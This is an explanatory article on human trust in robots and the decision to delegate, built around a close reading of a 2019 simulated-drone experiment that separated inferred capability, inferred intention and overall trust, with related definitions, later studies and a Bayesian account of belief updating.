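# Trust in robots and the decision to delegate: capability, intention and overall trust

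## What trust, reliance and delegation mean

Trust in robots is studied in psychology, robotics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). Researchers want to know how people decide to hand a task to a machine, such as an autopilot, a ship's navigation system, a drone or a self-driving car, and how well those decisions fit the machine's real merits. For example, a passenger who has watched a self-driving car merge, brake and get through roadworks may believe it can steer well, but be much less sure that it gives safety the same weight she does. It might leave a smaller safety margin than she would, to get her to work four minutes earlier. If someone asks her how far she trusts the car, from 0 to 100, she has to combine both opinions into one number.

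*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a similar passenger to distinguish the two opinions. Inferred capability is a person's estimate of how likely the machine is to succeed at a task it attempts. Inferred intention is a person's estimate of the goals or decision criteria behind the machine's choices. The passenger can infer the car's intention without supposing that it has a mind, and either of her estimates can be wrong. Intention alignment is the match between the goals she ascribes to the car and her own, which she considers poor in this example. These beliefs, with whatever else she uses to predict the car, make up her mental model of it.

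Overall trust is a person's single summary attitude towards a robot. Part of it may come from something other than her judgements of the robot's capability and intention, such as liking the brand, and this part is called the trust residual. The distinction matters in practice because, in Xie and colleagues' drone experiment, overall trust influenced people's choices but was not enough on its own to determine them.

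So far the passenger has only formed opinions. She delegates when she lets the car drive instead of driving herself. Reliance is a little broader because it also includes acting on a machine's output, such as following the car's suggested route. If she grabs the wheel, that is a takeover, and takeovers often have a downside.

### Three definitions of trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on work from sociology to neurology, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals when she is uncertain of the outcome and vulnerable to it. Both conditions matter. A passenger in a car that crawled along a rail in an empty yard would face little uncertainty and have nothing to lose, so she would hardly need to trust it.

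Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Intention here means the person's plan to use the machine, not the machine's goals, and using the word for both causes a fair amount of confusion. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their intentions. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence can also interfere. The passenger might trust the car and drive anyway because she likes driving, or distrust it and let it drive because she has broken her wrist, so inferring her trust from her behaviour would give the wrong answer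 in both cases.

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, which is about managers and employees, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) place trust one step closer to the act. They define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The person takes on risk only by acting on this willingness. They propose that people compare their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and go ahead if the trust is greater. A passenger whose trust in the car stays the same might therefore let it drive when she is alone but not when two children are in the back.

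Mayer and colleagues also insist that trust requires more than predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any. Likewise, people won't risk relying on a car that predictably reduces its safety margin.

Roboticists often prefer a third definition, which Xie and colleagues adopt. Trust is a hidden variable that summarises a person's past experience with a robot, helps her predict what it will do next, and influences her decision to rely on it. The definition assumes that people keep a summary because they don't remember every trip. "Hidden" means that no one can observe trust directly; ratings and choices are only signs of it. This definition is convenient for modelling trust over time, but a summary can lose the information that matters. If the passenger's experience is reduced to one quantity, that quantity doesn't separate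 her confidence in the steering from her doubts about the safety margin.

Trust also comes from experience, but people have some trust in a system before they first use it. Xie and colleagues call this dispositional trust, a trait that differs between people and stays fairly steady across situations. They contrast it with situational or learned trust, which comes from dealing with a particular system. Dispositional trust should matter most at the start, when people have little else to go on. Psychologists can measure it with moderate consistency. Lee and See report that people's scores on a standard questionnaire about trusting others correlated at 0.56 with their scores seven months later.

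The evidence that Lee and See collect does not support the idea that trusting people are more likely to miss a machine's failures. In one experiment, by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This is one condition of one study, and Lee and See call the result unexpected, but it is a reason not to treat a trusting temperament as a defect in judgement.

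### Three vocabularies for capability and intention

Economists have often treated trust as a probability, namely the chance one gives to the other party's doing what one needs. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, reply that the number comes from somewhere, and that where it comes from affects what people do. They build a degree of trust out of the strength of separate beliefs, each between 0 and 1:

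degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity means outside conditions, such as weather and traffic. Ability is the belief that the other party can do the task. Willingness is the belief that it will do it, which for a thinking agent means that it intends to and will not change its mind.

If conditions are perfect, so that opportunity is 1, a partner with ability 0.9 and willingness 0.6 scores 0.54, as does one with ability 0.6 and willingness 0.9. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a person may well delegate to one and refuse the other, and that training can help with poor ability but not with poor motivation. Their own formula can't capture these differences because it multiplies the values and gives both partners the same score. If they are right about the choice, the decision must depend directly on the separate beliefs. The formula also assumes that the beliefs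 are independent, which seems doubtful, because a passenger who catches her car taking safety shortcuts might start to doubt its ability to steer as well.

Mayer and colleagues divide the grounds of trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Because ability is specific to a domain, we need to specify what we trust someone to do. A brilliant technical analyst, for example, may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Transfer occurs when a belief about one task carries over to another. Mayer and colleagues suspect that beliefs about ability may not transfer well between dissimilar tasks.

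Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the user's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

| Vocabulary | Nearest to capability | In between | Nearest to intention |
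|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Lee and See | Performance | Process | Purpose |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | Competence | No separate term | Willingness |

The outer columns match fairly well, but the middle one, which pairs integrity with process, does not. Integrity is closer to intention, since it concerns which principles the other party follows. Process can involve either capability or intention. For example, an algorithm may be wrong for a snowy road because it cannot detect the lane markings, or because it puts too little weight on skidding. The two schemes also classify reliability differently, which the management scholar Mishra had listed as a ground of trust. Lee and See put it under performance, while Mayer and colleagues say that a lack of it would damage the perception of integrity. Lee and See also describe predictability as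 a feature of performance in their text but list it under process in their table. These differences suggest that consistent behaviour is evidence about both what a machine can do and what it is trying to do.

The intention column also has gaps. A car can meet the purpose criterion by doing exactly what its designers built it to do, even if they built it to earn a taxi company more fares per hour. The passenger has no doubt that the car will drive her to work, but its willingness to do that task doesn't mean it shares her goals.

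### What intention can mean for a machine

Lee and See say that automation lacks intentionality, meaning it has no motives of its own. They add that it carries the intentions of its designers, who give it a purpose, and that people tend to attribute motives to it anyway as it becomes more sophisticated or begins to talk.

More literally, a machine's intention could also be the rule by which it chooses actions. Some planning software scores the possible outcomes of each action, weights each score by how likely the outcome is, and takes the action with the highest total. Engineers call these scores a utility function, and they are the nearest thing such a machine has to goals. If a self-driving car's software scores early arrival highly and subtracts little for a near miss, the car will leave small safety margins even if its designers meant well.

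Xie and colleagues use "inferred intention" for what a person believes the machine is trying to achieve, and distinguish it from the machine's true utility function. For example, a self-driving car's designers may have wanted caution, while its utility function may reward speed and its passenger may believe that it would protect her at anyone else's expense. She decides whether to delegate to the car based on that belief, but whether she regrets the decision depends on the car's utility function.

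### Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied upon

Many philosophers would object to this way of talking. The objection goes back to *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which held that trusting someone means depending on that person's goodwill, while mere reliance can rest on habit, fear or self-interest. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his daily routine to set their clocks. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken anything for their sake. Baier also writes that "We can still rely where we no longer trust." After someone has poisoned food on the shelves, shoppers may keep buying because they count on new security guards to deter poisoners, even though they don't trust anybody.

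According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust requires relying on the other party to be competent and willing, and being vulnerable to betrayal. By this standard, a passenger can rely on a car and be disappointed if it fails, but it cannot betray her because it has no goodwill to depend on. The philosopher Karen Jones drew much the same line in 1996, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reproduces: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." Her words "or artificial" allow for trust in a machine, but only one with something like a will.

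Other theorists use the word "trust" more widely. Castelfranchi and Falcone require only the one who trusts, not the thing trusted, to have goals and beliefs. In *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998), on systems of many interacting software agents, they had already counted reliance on objects and tools as a basic, non-social form of trust. But the disagreement is not only about how to use the word.

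What people believe about a partner affects their decision to delegate, whether or not the belief is true. Lee and See describe a laboratory study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which people ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to a human operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. People who thought they had a human partner were more likely to delegate when they believed that others saw them as untrustworthy. For people who thought they had an automatic controller, that belief made no difference, and the decision followed trust more closely.

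Baier asks what trust is and when a person is entitled to it, which no experiment on delegation could answer, so this does not refute her. Someone who wants to predict whether the passenger will take the wheel can leave that question open, because what the passenger ascribes to the car will affect her decision either way. Baier's own account also resembles the division into capability and intention. In *Trust*, a later set of lectures, she describes the belief inside trust as a belief in the other's goodwill and competence. The objection still holds for blame, though. If the car cuts its safety margin and hurts someone, calling that a betrayal by the car would put too little blame on the company that chose the scoring.

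### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

Calibration means matching a person's belief or reliance to what the machine deserves. The passenger is well calibrated if she lets the car drive on clear motorways, where its record is good, and drives herself in heavy snow, where its record is poor. This requires her to trust particular functions separately, which Lee and See call functional specificity. If she had one level of trust for the whole car, she would rely on it too much in snow or too little on motorways.

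Over-reliance is using a machine where it should not be used. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Under-reliance is failing to use a machine where it should be used, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. It is harder to spot than an accident, and disuse alone does not prove it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to act safely. If the malfunctions were serious, their distrust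 may have been justified.

Lee and See define calibration as a match between trust and the automation's capabilities. The passenger's trust also needs to match how the car ranks competing goals. She could know its accident record exactly and still be badly wrong about what it will do when her being on time conflicts with a cyclist's safety.

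## The drone experiment that separated capability, intention and overall trust

The passenger's problem is hard to study on a real road, because nobody can vary a car's steering skill and its priorities separately. Xie and colleagues, working in Singapore, used simulated drones instead, which let them set skill and risk tolerance independently. They recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, and had them repeatedly decide whether to let a drone choose its own destination. They wanted to know whether a person's overall trust rating was enough to predict that decision, or whether her views of the drone's skill and aims also mattered.

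### The rules of the game

The survey took half an hour and paid three dollars, and people who scored well had a chance at ten more. In every scenario the drone could go to location A or location B. The participant first marked where she would send it, where she thought it would go, and whether it would succeed there. Then she either let the drone decide or took over and sent it to A or B herself. Taking over always deducted points (three, in the published example). A successful mission earned the points available at that location. A failed one earned nothing, so a participant who had taken over lost points.

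After deciding, she used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate her agreement with three statements. The statement for inferred capability was that the drone "is excellent at finding the targets in all weather conditions". The one for inferred intention was that the drone tried to find more targets by choosing the riskier option. The one for overall trust was that she trusted the drone, overall, to perform the task autonomously. Xie and colleagues report these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

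Everyone started with searching and then went on to two new tasks, whose order varied between participants.

| Task | Skill the drone needs | Trade-off between A and B | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Taking photos in different weather | More targets or a better chance of success | 5 |
| Mapping | Taking photos in different weather | Wider coverage or higher accuracy | 3 |
| Fire-fighting | Putting out fires of different intensity | More targets or a better chance of success | 3 |

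Mapping needs the same skill as searching, but the weather is the same at both locations, so the choice is no longer about risk. Fire-fighting needs a new skill, and the choice is again about risk. Participants saw the outcome of every search but not of the mapping or fire-fighting missions, so they had to judge the drone in those tasks from what they had learned during the searches.

Xie and colleagues told 200 of the participants that their partner was a robot, and the other 200 that another player would choose the drone's destination by remote control. Both groups in fact dealt with the same software. The analyses of transfer, trust and delegation below use only the robot group.

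### Four drones that differed in skill and appetite for risk

Each participant encountered only one of four types of drone. Two types had high capability and two had low capability, and this capability determined how often a search succeeded.

| Weather | High capability | Low capability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 66% |
| Rain | 83% | 0% |
| Thunderstorm | 66% | 0% |

Within each pair, one drone was a risk-taker and the other was cautious. Both chose by adding up probability-weighted scores, as the passenger's car might. The difference lay in the scores, which came from an exponential utility function, a standard tool in economics for describing attitudes to risk:

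U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α, if α is not 0

U(o) = o, if α is 0

Here o is the outcome, such as the number of targets found, and α determines how much risk the drone takes. When α is positive, each extra target adds less value than the one before, which makes the drone less likely to gamble on finding many. A negative α has the opposite effect. The risk-taking drones had an α of −0.2 and the cautious ones an α of 0.8.

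In the published paper, the second line mistakenly gives α instead of o. That would give a drone with no preference about risk a score of zero for every outcome, whether or not it found any targets. The correct value is o, the outcome itself, because the first line approaches o as α approaches zero. The error does not affect the results, since none of the drones had an α of zero.

Suppose a highly capable drone can either photograph 2 targets in clear weather, where it always succeeds, or try to photograph 5 in a thunderstorm, where it succeeds 66% of the time. A failure scores zero. For a risk-taking drone, 2 targets score 2.46 and 5 score 8.59. Its expected score in the storm is 8.59 × 0.66 = 5.67, so it flies into the storm. For a cautious drone, 2 targets score 1.00 and 5 score only 1.23. Its expected score in the storm is 1.23 × 0.66 = 0.81, so it chooses the clear weather.

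The storm yields 3.3 targets on average, so in this case the cautious drone is the one that gives up points. It would go for the 5 targets only if its chance of getting them were at least about 81%. The risk-taking drone would go for them at any chance above 29%, and a drone with no preference about risk would do so at any chance above 40%.

The low-capability drones' choices are harder to explain. Their chance of success in rain or a thunderstorm was zero, so if they had used their own success rates, neither would ever have chosen those conditions over clear weather. The risk-taker and the cautious drone would then have made the same choices whenever a clear location was available. Participants did notice a difference between them, so these drones probably used other probabilities. They may have used the ones on the participant's screen, which were 50%, 30% and 10% in the published example,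 but Xie and colleagues don't say. If so, the low-capability risk-taker chose risky locations using probabilities that badly overstated its own ability.

### What people worked out about their drone

After the searching task, people gave the high-capability drones an average capability rating of 0.52 and the low-capability drones 0.29. They rated the risk-taking drones at 0.66 for risk-taking and the cautious drones at 0.42. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. Xie and colleagues say they used only the 200 participants in the robot group, but the degrees of freedom in their tests (398) fit all 400 participants, so it is unclear whose ratings these are.

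A rating of 0.52 can be reasonable for a drone that never fails in clear weather and succeeds two times in three in a thunderstorm. The slider measured agreement that the drone was "excellent" in all weather, and someone who thinks it succeeds 83% of the time might agree only halfway. The ratings can show that people ranked the drones correctly, but not whether they estimated the success rates accurately.

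At the end of the survey, participants chose which of four descriptions fitted their partner. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Actual type | Correct in robot group | Correct in human group |
|---|---|---|
| High capability, risk-taking | 65% | 75% |
| High capability, cautious | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Low capability, risk-taking | 70% | 65% |
| Low capability, cautious | 52.5% | 25% |

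People had the most trouble identifying the cautious low-capability drone. In the robot group, 22.5% mistook it for the cautious high-capability drone, as did 52.5% in the human group. Most people in the human group noticed its caution, with 77.5% choosing one of the two descriptions that included "conservative", but 62.5% of the group called it highly capable. A machine that avoids hard jobs gives people few chances to see that it can't do them. Xie and colleagues suggest that this drone succeeded more often because it chose safer locations, and that people had no other drone to compare it with.

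These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit 40 people per type of drone. Splitting 200 people equally between four types should give 50 each, and there is no explanation for the missing 10 people per type.

Xie and colleagues conclude that people infer capability and intention from observing a robot's performance. The ratings do differ in the right directions, but some of the evidence about intention may have come directly from the instructions. The published example screen, from the human group, includes a line giving the other player an 80% chance of picking location A and a 20% chance of picking B, based on earlier scenarios. If every screen had a line like this, participants didn't have to work out their partner's habits purely from watching.

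### Carrying beliefs over to mapping and fire-fighting

If a belief carries over completely to a new task, the person's rating should stay the same. Xie and colleagues therefore measured how much each person's rating changed, in either direction, between the search task and a later task, and took a smaller change to mean more transfer.

| Rating | Average change from searching to mapping | Average change from searching to fire-fighting |
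|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Intention | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The researchers had predicted that capability would transfer better to mapping, which needs the same skill, and that intention would transfer better to fire-fighting, which involves the same choice about risk. Both predictions held, with p-values of 0.02 for capability and 0.0003 for intention. (The paper mistakenly reports that intention transferred better to mapping. The change in intention was larger there, which means it transferred less.) For overall trust, the two changes did not differ significantly, so a researcher who had collected only overall trust ratings would have missed the pattern.

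The difference for capability is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. People's opinions of the drone's skill changed only slightly more when the job switched from photography to putting out fires than when it stayed photography, so they seem to have mostly carried those opinions over to the new task. It's also hard to judge how large a change is, because the comparison has no baseline. If someone might move a slider by 0.1 between two searches for no particular reason, a change of 0.14 would mean their opinion had transferred almost completely.

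The difference for intention is larger, but it may partly reflect a change in the question. Xie and colleagues adapted their questions to each task, and a statement about choosing the riskier option makes little sense in the mapping task, where both locations carry the same risk. If the mapping version asked about accuracy instead, a person could hold the same belief about the drone's attitude to risk and still give a very different rating. Few other experiments could help settle this, because most studies of trust in robots use one set of tasks in one environment (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024).

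### What went into the trust rating

Xie and colleagues next tested whether the capability and intention ratings could account for the trust rating. Each person supplied several ratings, and some people trust everything more than others do, so they used a mixed model. It gives every person, scenario and task its own starting level, known as a random intercept, and then estimates what the other ratings add. Without the starting levels, the result was:

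trust = 0.21 + 0.42 × capability + 0.18 × intention

If someone's capability rating rises by 0.5, her trust rating should therefore rise by 0.21, compared with only 0.09 for the same rise in her intention rating. Both effects were highly statistically significant.

In this equation, "intention" is the rating of how much risk the drone takes, not how well its aims match the person's own. So the equation implies that people trusted a drone more if they thought it took more risks, which seems strange, especially for those who would have preferred it to be careful. The wording of the statement could explain this, because saying that a drone tries to find more targets sounds like praise, even if the rest of the sentence mentions risk. Some people may also push all three sliders to the right when they are pleased. The random intercepts account for people who always give high ratings, but not for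 people whose ratings change with their mood after each mission.

The trust residual is a person's trust rating minus the value the equation gives. If her rating is 0.66 and the equation gives 0.56, her residual is 0.10. It might reflect the drone's appearance, for example, or just random error in where she put the slider.

### What predicted the decision to delegate

For the decision itself, Xie and colleagues used a logistic regression, which is a standard way to predict a choice between two options. It adds up the effects of several factors to get the log-odds of delegating, and a formula then turns the log-odds into a probability. They included the capability and intention ratings, the trust residual and the participant's own preference:

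log-odds = 1.36 + 0.94 × capability − 1.80 × intention + 2.46 × residual − 2.35 × preference + 3.99 × preference × intention

probability of delegating = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Preference is 1 if the participant would have sent the drone to the riskier location in searching or fire-fighting, or to the more accurate one in mapping, and 0 otherwise. It applies to a single scenario, so the same person's preference can change from one scenario to the next.

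The last term in the equation for the log-odds applies only when preference is 1, and it is large enough to reverse the effect of intention. For people who wanted the safer location, the coefficient of intention is −1.80, so they delegated less to drones that they saw as risk-takers. For people who wanted the riskier location, it is −1.80 + 3.99 = 2.19, so they delegated more to those drones. Xie and colleagues interpret this as an effect of intention alignment.

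An example shows how big the effect is. Suppose a person rates the drone's capability at 0.5 and has a trust residual of zero. If she wants the safer location and rates the drone's risk-taking at 0.2, the log-odds are 1.36 + 0.47 − 0.36 = 1.47, a probability of about 81%. The table shows how the result changes if she rates its risk-taking at 0.8, and gives the results for somebody who wants the riskier location.

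| | Risk-taking rated 0.2 | Risk-taking rated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted overall trust | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Chance of delegating if she wants the safer location | 81% | 60% |
| Chance of delegating if she wants the riskier location | 48% | 77% |

Predicted trust goes up in both cases, but the person who wants the safer location becomes less likely to delegate, the opposite of what we would expect from her trust rating alone.

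This example probably overstates the contrast slightly. The equation for trust has no term for preference, so it predicts the same rise in trust for everyone. If people who wanted the safer location trusted risk-takers less, the difference would appear in their residuals, which the example sets to zero. However, the decision model includes the residual, and intention alignment still has a large effect in that model.

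Capability had a weaker effect on the decision. For a person who wants the safer location and rates the drone's risk-taking at 0.2, raising the capability rating from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the chance of delegating from about 77% to 85%.

### Does anything matter beyond overall trust?

Overall trust clearly mattered. The coefficient of the trust residual is 2.46, so if a person's trust is 0.2 higher than her other ratings predict, her chance of delegating rises from 81% to about 88%. Xie and colleagues conclude that overall trust is not sufficient by itself and that people combine it with their estimates of capability and intention.

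But their decision model doesn't quite test this, because it replaces the trust rating with the trust residual, which leaves out the part of trust that comes from capability and intention. If a good capability rating makes a person trust the drone, and that trust makes her delegate, the effect will be included in the capability coefficient. The coefficient of 0.94 could therefore mean that capability has an effect of its own, or that it works entirely through trust.

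The published coefficients allow a rough check, which Xie and colleagues did not make. The residual is the trust rating minus what the first equation predicts:

residual = trust − 0.21 − 0.42 × capability − 0.18 × intention

Putting this into the decision model changes the coefficient of capability to 0.94 − 2.46 × 0.42, which is −0.09. The coefficient of intention becomes −1.80 − 2.46 × 0.18, or −2.24, for people who want the safer location. For people who want the riskier one, adding 3.99 makes it 1.75. The whole model is then:

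log-odds = 0.84 − 0.09 × capability − 2.24 × intention + 2.46 × trust − 2.35 × preference + 3.99 × preference × intention

If two people have the same overall trust in the drone and differ only in how capable they think it is, the model predicts practically the same decision from both. It predicts quite different decisions if they differ instead in how well they think the drone's attitude to risk matches what they want. The calculation is only approximate, because both models have random intercepts, which account for part of what the residual leaves out. But −0.09 is tiny next to the standard error of 0.32 on the original capability coefficient. There is strong evidence that intention alignment helps predict the decision beyond overall trust, but only weak evidence that capability does.

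Xie and colleagues also compared the complete model with four simpler ones using two scores, AIC and BIC. Both scores fall when a model fits the data better and rise with each term it uses, so lower is better. The table gives each simpler model's distance from the complete model. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from how the scores are calculated. Each term adds 2 points to AIC and, with 2,000 decisions, about 7.6 to BIC, so each term a simpler model lacks adds about 5.6 points to the difference between its AIC and BIC distances.

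| Model | AIC | BIC | Terms missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without trust residual | 37.41 | 31.80 | 1 |
| Without capability | 39.29 | 28.09 | 2 |
| Trust only | 81.98 | 59.58 | 4 |
| Without intention | 83.58 | 66.77 | 3 |

The complete model has five terms, so a trust-only model missing four of them contains only trust. It therefore seems to leave out the participant's own preference between locations, although Xie and colleagues describe it as otherwise the same as the complete model. That makes the comparison unfair. A better test would have included the preference in both models and then measured how much the beliefs about the drone added, which might have reduced the 82-point difference.

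The score for leaving out capability is also misleading, because that model is missing two terms. The other may well be the trust residual. If so, capability would account for only about 2 of the 39 points, since dropping the residual alone worsens the score by 37. The model without intention, which seems to keep capability and the residual, scores slightly worse than trust alone. Splitting trust into capability and everything else apparently did not improve the score, which agrees with the rough check above.

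The rules of the game may explain this. A participant who took over chose the destination, but the same drone still had to fly there and do the job. In discussing the human group, Xie and colleagues suggest that people may have regarded capability as a property of the drone. If a drone is equally bad at photography whoever sends it, its lack of skill gives a participant no reason to give up three points for a takeover. Taking over helps her only if she expects the drone to choose a different destination from the one she wants.

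So the game made intention alignment matter and gave capability little chance to affect the decision. In a car, a passenger who takes the wheel replaces the car's skill with her own, so her opinion of its steering could affect her decision in ways this experiment couldn't detect. The result partly supports Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim that people's decisions depend on separate beliefs and not only on their combined strength, but it does so mainly for intention alignment, in a game about destinations.

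### When people thought their partner was human

The group who believed they had a human partner reported higher overall trust, even though both groups had the same software as a partner. They also rated their partner's way of making decisions as more similar to their own, and more often expected it to choose the location they wanted. Their capability ratings did not differ significantly from the robot group's, which makes sense if they thought the other player only chose where the drone went.

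They did not delegate significantly more, however (p = 0.32). Xie and colleagues mention "marginal evidence" of more delegation to the highly capable risk-taker, which is a generous description of a p-value of 0.12. A small difference between the two groups could still have gone undetected. Xie and colleagues had expected people to trust a human partner more, and people's ratings supported this, but their delegation decisions did not confirm it. Trust ratings and behaviour often differ in this way in other experiments too.

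### When and how people gave their ratings

Participants rated the drone after deciding whether to delegate to it. Someone who had just given up three points to take over might report low trust to make her decision look sensible, which would make trust look more closely related to delegation than it is. In the search task, participants had also seen the outcome before giving their ratings. A failed mission could lower their trust after the decision, and using that lower rating to predict the decision could obscure the relationship. The models show that ratings and decisions are related, but they can't show that the trust came before the decisions.

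One way around this is to use ratings from an earlier round. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tests whether people's earlier beliefs and self-confidence predict delegation, measured by whether they accept an AI system's output in three tasks with fixed accuracy. Xie and colleagues could have tried something similar with their own data, since each participant rated the drone after every scenario.

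They also measured each belief with a single slider for most of the experiment. According to *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), which presents a questionnaire about several aspects of trust, asking whether someone trusts a robot may be too vague, but one question may be enough if it specifies what the robot is supposed to do. The drone statement mentions "the task", but it's not clear whether the task includes choosing a location or only flying there and taking the photos. Someone who assumed it didn't include choosing a location would leave her doubts about the drone's choices out of her trust rating. Intention alignment would then seem to add something to trust only because the trust question didn't cover it. Xie and colleagues also included eight questions from a longer trust scale by Kristin Schaefer, but they don't report whether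 using these would change the result.

"Intention" also had a narrow meaning in this experiment. In two of the three tasks it meant an attitude to risk, and in the third it meant a choice between coverage and accuracy. Participants didn't have to consider whether the drone was working for someone else's benefit or would sacrifice a bystander to finish its mission. The passenger's worry about her car includes a conflict between her interests and other people's, which none of these tasks involved.

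A smaller discrepancy is that Xie and colleagues count ten scenarios per person, or 2,000 decisions from 200 people, although five searches, three mapping missions and three fires make eleven. The gaps between their AIC and BIC scores fit 2,000 decisions almost exactly, so they seem to have left one scenario out of the analysis. They don't say which one or why.

### Later experiments

No replication of the drone experiment appears to have been published. The same laboratory built on it a year later in *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), in which 28 people filled shopping lists together with a real robot. But in that experiment the robot had to work out what the person wanted, instead of the other way round. Nobody had to choose between delegating and taking over, so it can't confirm or contradict the earlier results about delegation.

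The closest independent test is probably *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024). In it, 24 students searched 40 sites for hidden threats, and at each site a system recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. The robot protected a soldier's health but took about 15 seconds to deploy, so students who cared most about health wanted different advice from those who cared most about time. Each student played three missions with three versions of the system. One version learned how the student weighed health against time and adopted the same weights, while the other two kept their own.

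Players gave the version that adopted their weights an average trust rating of 0.65, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for the others. They followed its recommendation at 35.6 of the 40 sites, compared with 28.2 and 28.7. Intention alignment therefore raised both overall trust and agreement here. This fits the idea that people care about a machine's priorities, but it isn't evidence that they ignore those priorities when they rate trust. Bhat and colleagues asked about trust in a system that only recommended choices, so players could hardly rate it without thinking about its choices, whereas people could respond to the drone statement without thinking about the drone's choices.

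The rise in agreement is also weaker evidence of trust than it appears. Bhat and colleagues found that players made very similar choices whichever version they had, and that the adaptive version had learned to match those choices. A player who was going to send in the armoured robot anyway counts as agreeing with a system that recommends it, even if she ignored the recommendation. Delegating in the drone game, by contrast, meant giving up control of the choice.

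Before the experiment with students, Bhat and colleagues had simulated the same mission with artificial players. In the simulation, mismatched priorities lowered trust mainly when threats were common. When threats were rare, the system could keep the player's trust because its bad advice seldom had consequences. If real people respond the same way, the effect of intention alignment in the drone experiment may depend on how often the drone's choices went wrong, which Xie and colleagues did not vary separately from the drone's skill and how much risk it took.

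## How people judge what a robot can do

A passenger getting into a self-driving car for the first time already has some expectation of how well it will drive. She watches it merge onto a motorway and revises that expectation according to how well it merges. Then she has to decide whether to let it park in a tight space, which she has never seen it do. Her guess about parking depends on her original expectation, on how much the merge changed it, and on how similar she thinks merging and parking are.

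### Counting successes and failures

The simplest formal version of this process is a count. The passenger starts as if she had already seen the car attempt the task a few times, and she adds each real attempt to the total:

estimated capability = successes / (successes + failures)

A person who starts with 8 imagined successes and 2 imagined failures estimates the car's chance of success at 0.80. If the car then fails once, she has 8 successes in 11 attempts, and her estimate falls to 0.73. Someone who knows nothing about the car might start with one imagined success and one imagined failure, which statisticians call a flat prior. The same failure lowers her estimate from 0.50 to 0.33, a larger drop because she has less earlier experience, real or imagined, to weigh against it.

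Statisticians call this the Beta-Binomial model. It follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief from evidence, if the car has a fixed chance of success at the task and each attempt is independent of the others.

A success would have raised the first passenger's estimate only from 0.80 to 0.82, whereas a failure lowers it by 0.07, because she expected the car to succeed. People who react more strongly to a machine's failures than to its successes may therefore still be judging it fairly.

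The order of events doesn't affect the final estimate, but it does affect the estimates along the way. If a passenger with a flat prior sees a car fail once and then succeed twice, her estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.33, 0.50 and then 0.60. If the failure comes last, it goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.75 and then 0.60. A passenger who gives up on the car at 0.33 never sees the two successes, so an early failure can do lasting damage to trust even when people count correctly.

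### Where the starting estimate comes from

The starting estimate depends partly on dispositional trust, a person's general willingness to trust automation. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people estimated an AI system's accuracy at three tasks before seeing it do them. Estimates were 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of dispositional trust. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly also gave higher estimates.

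To learn how firmly people held these estimates, the researchers also asked each person what she would believe if the system's next answer were right, and what she would believe if it were wrong. A wide gap between the two replies means that she will change her mind easily. Under the count rule, the gap is 1 divided by one more than the number of imagined attempts. The passenger with 10 imagined attempts would reply 0.82 and 0.73, a gap of 1/11. With a flat prior, she would reply 0.67 and 0.33, a gap of 1/3.

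### How people depart from the count

When real answers came in, people in this experiment changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average by only 0.52 of the amount the rule required. At that rate, the passenger who starts at 0.80 and sees a failure would drop to 0.76 instead of 0.73. Psychologists call this conservatism. The researchers calculated the required change from people's own replies about imagined answers, so people changed their minds less than those replies implied they would.

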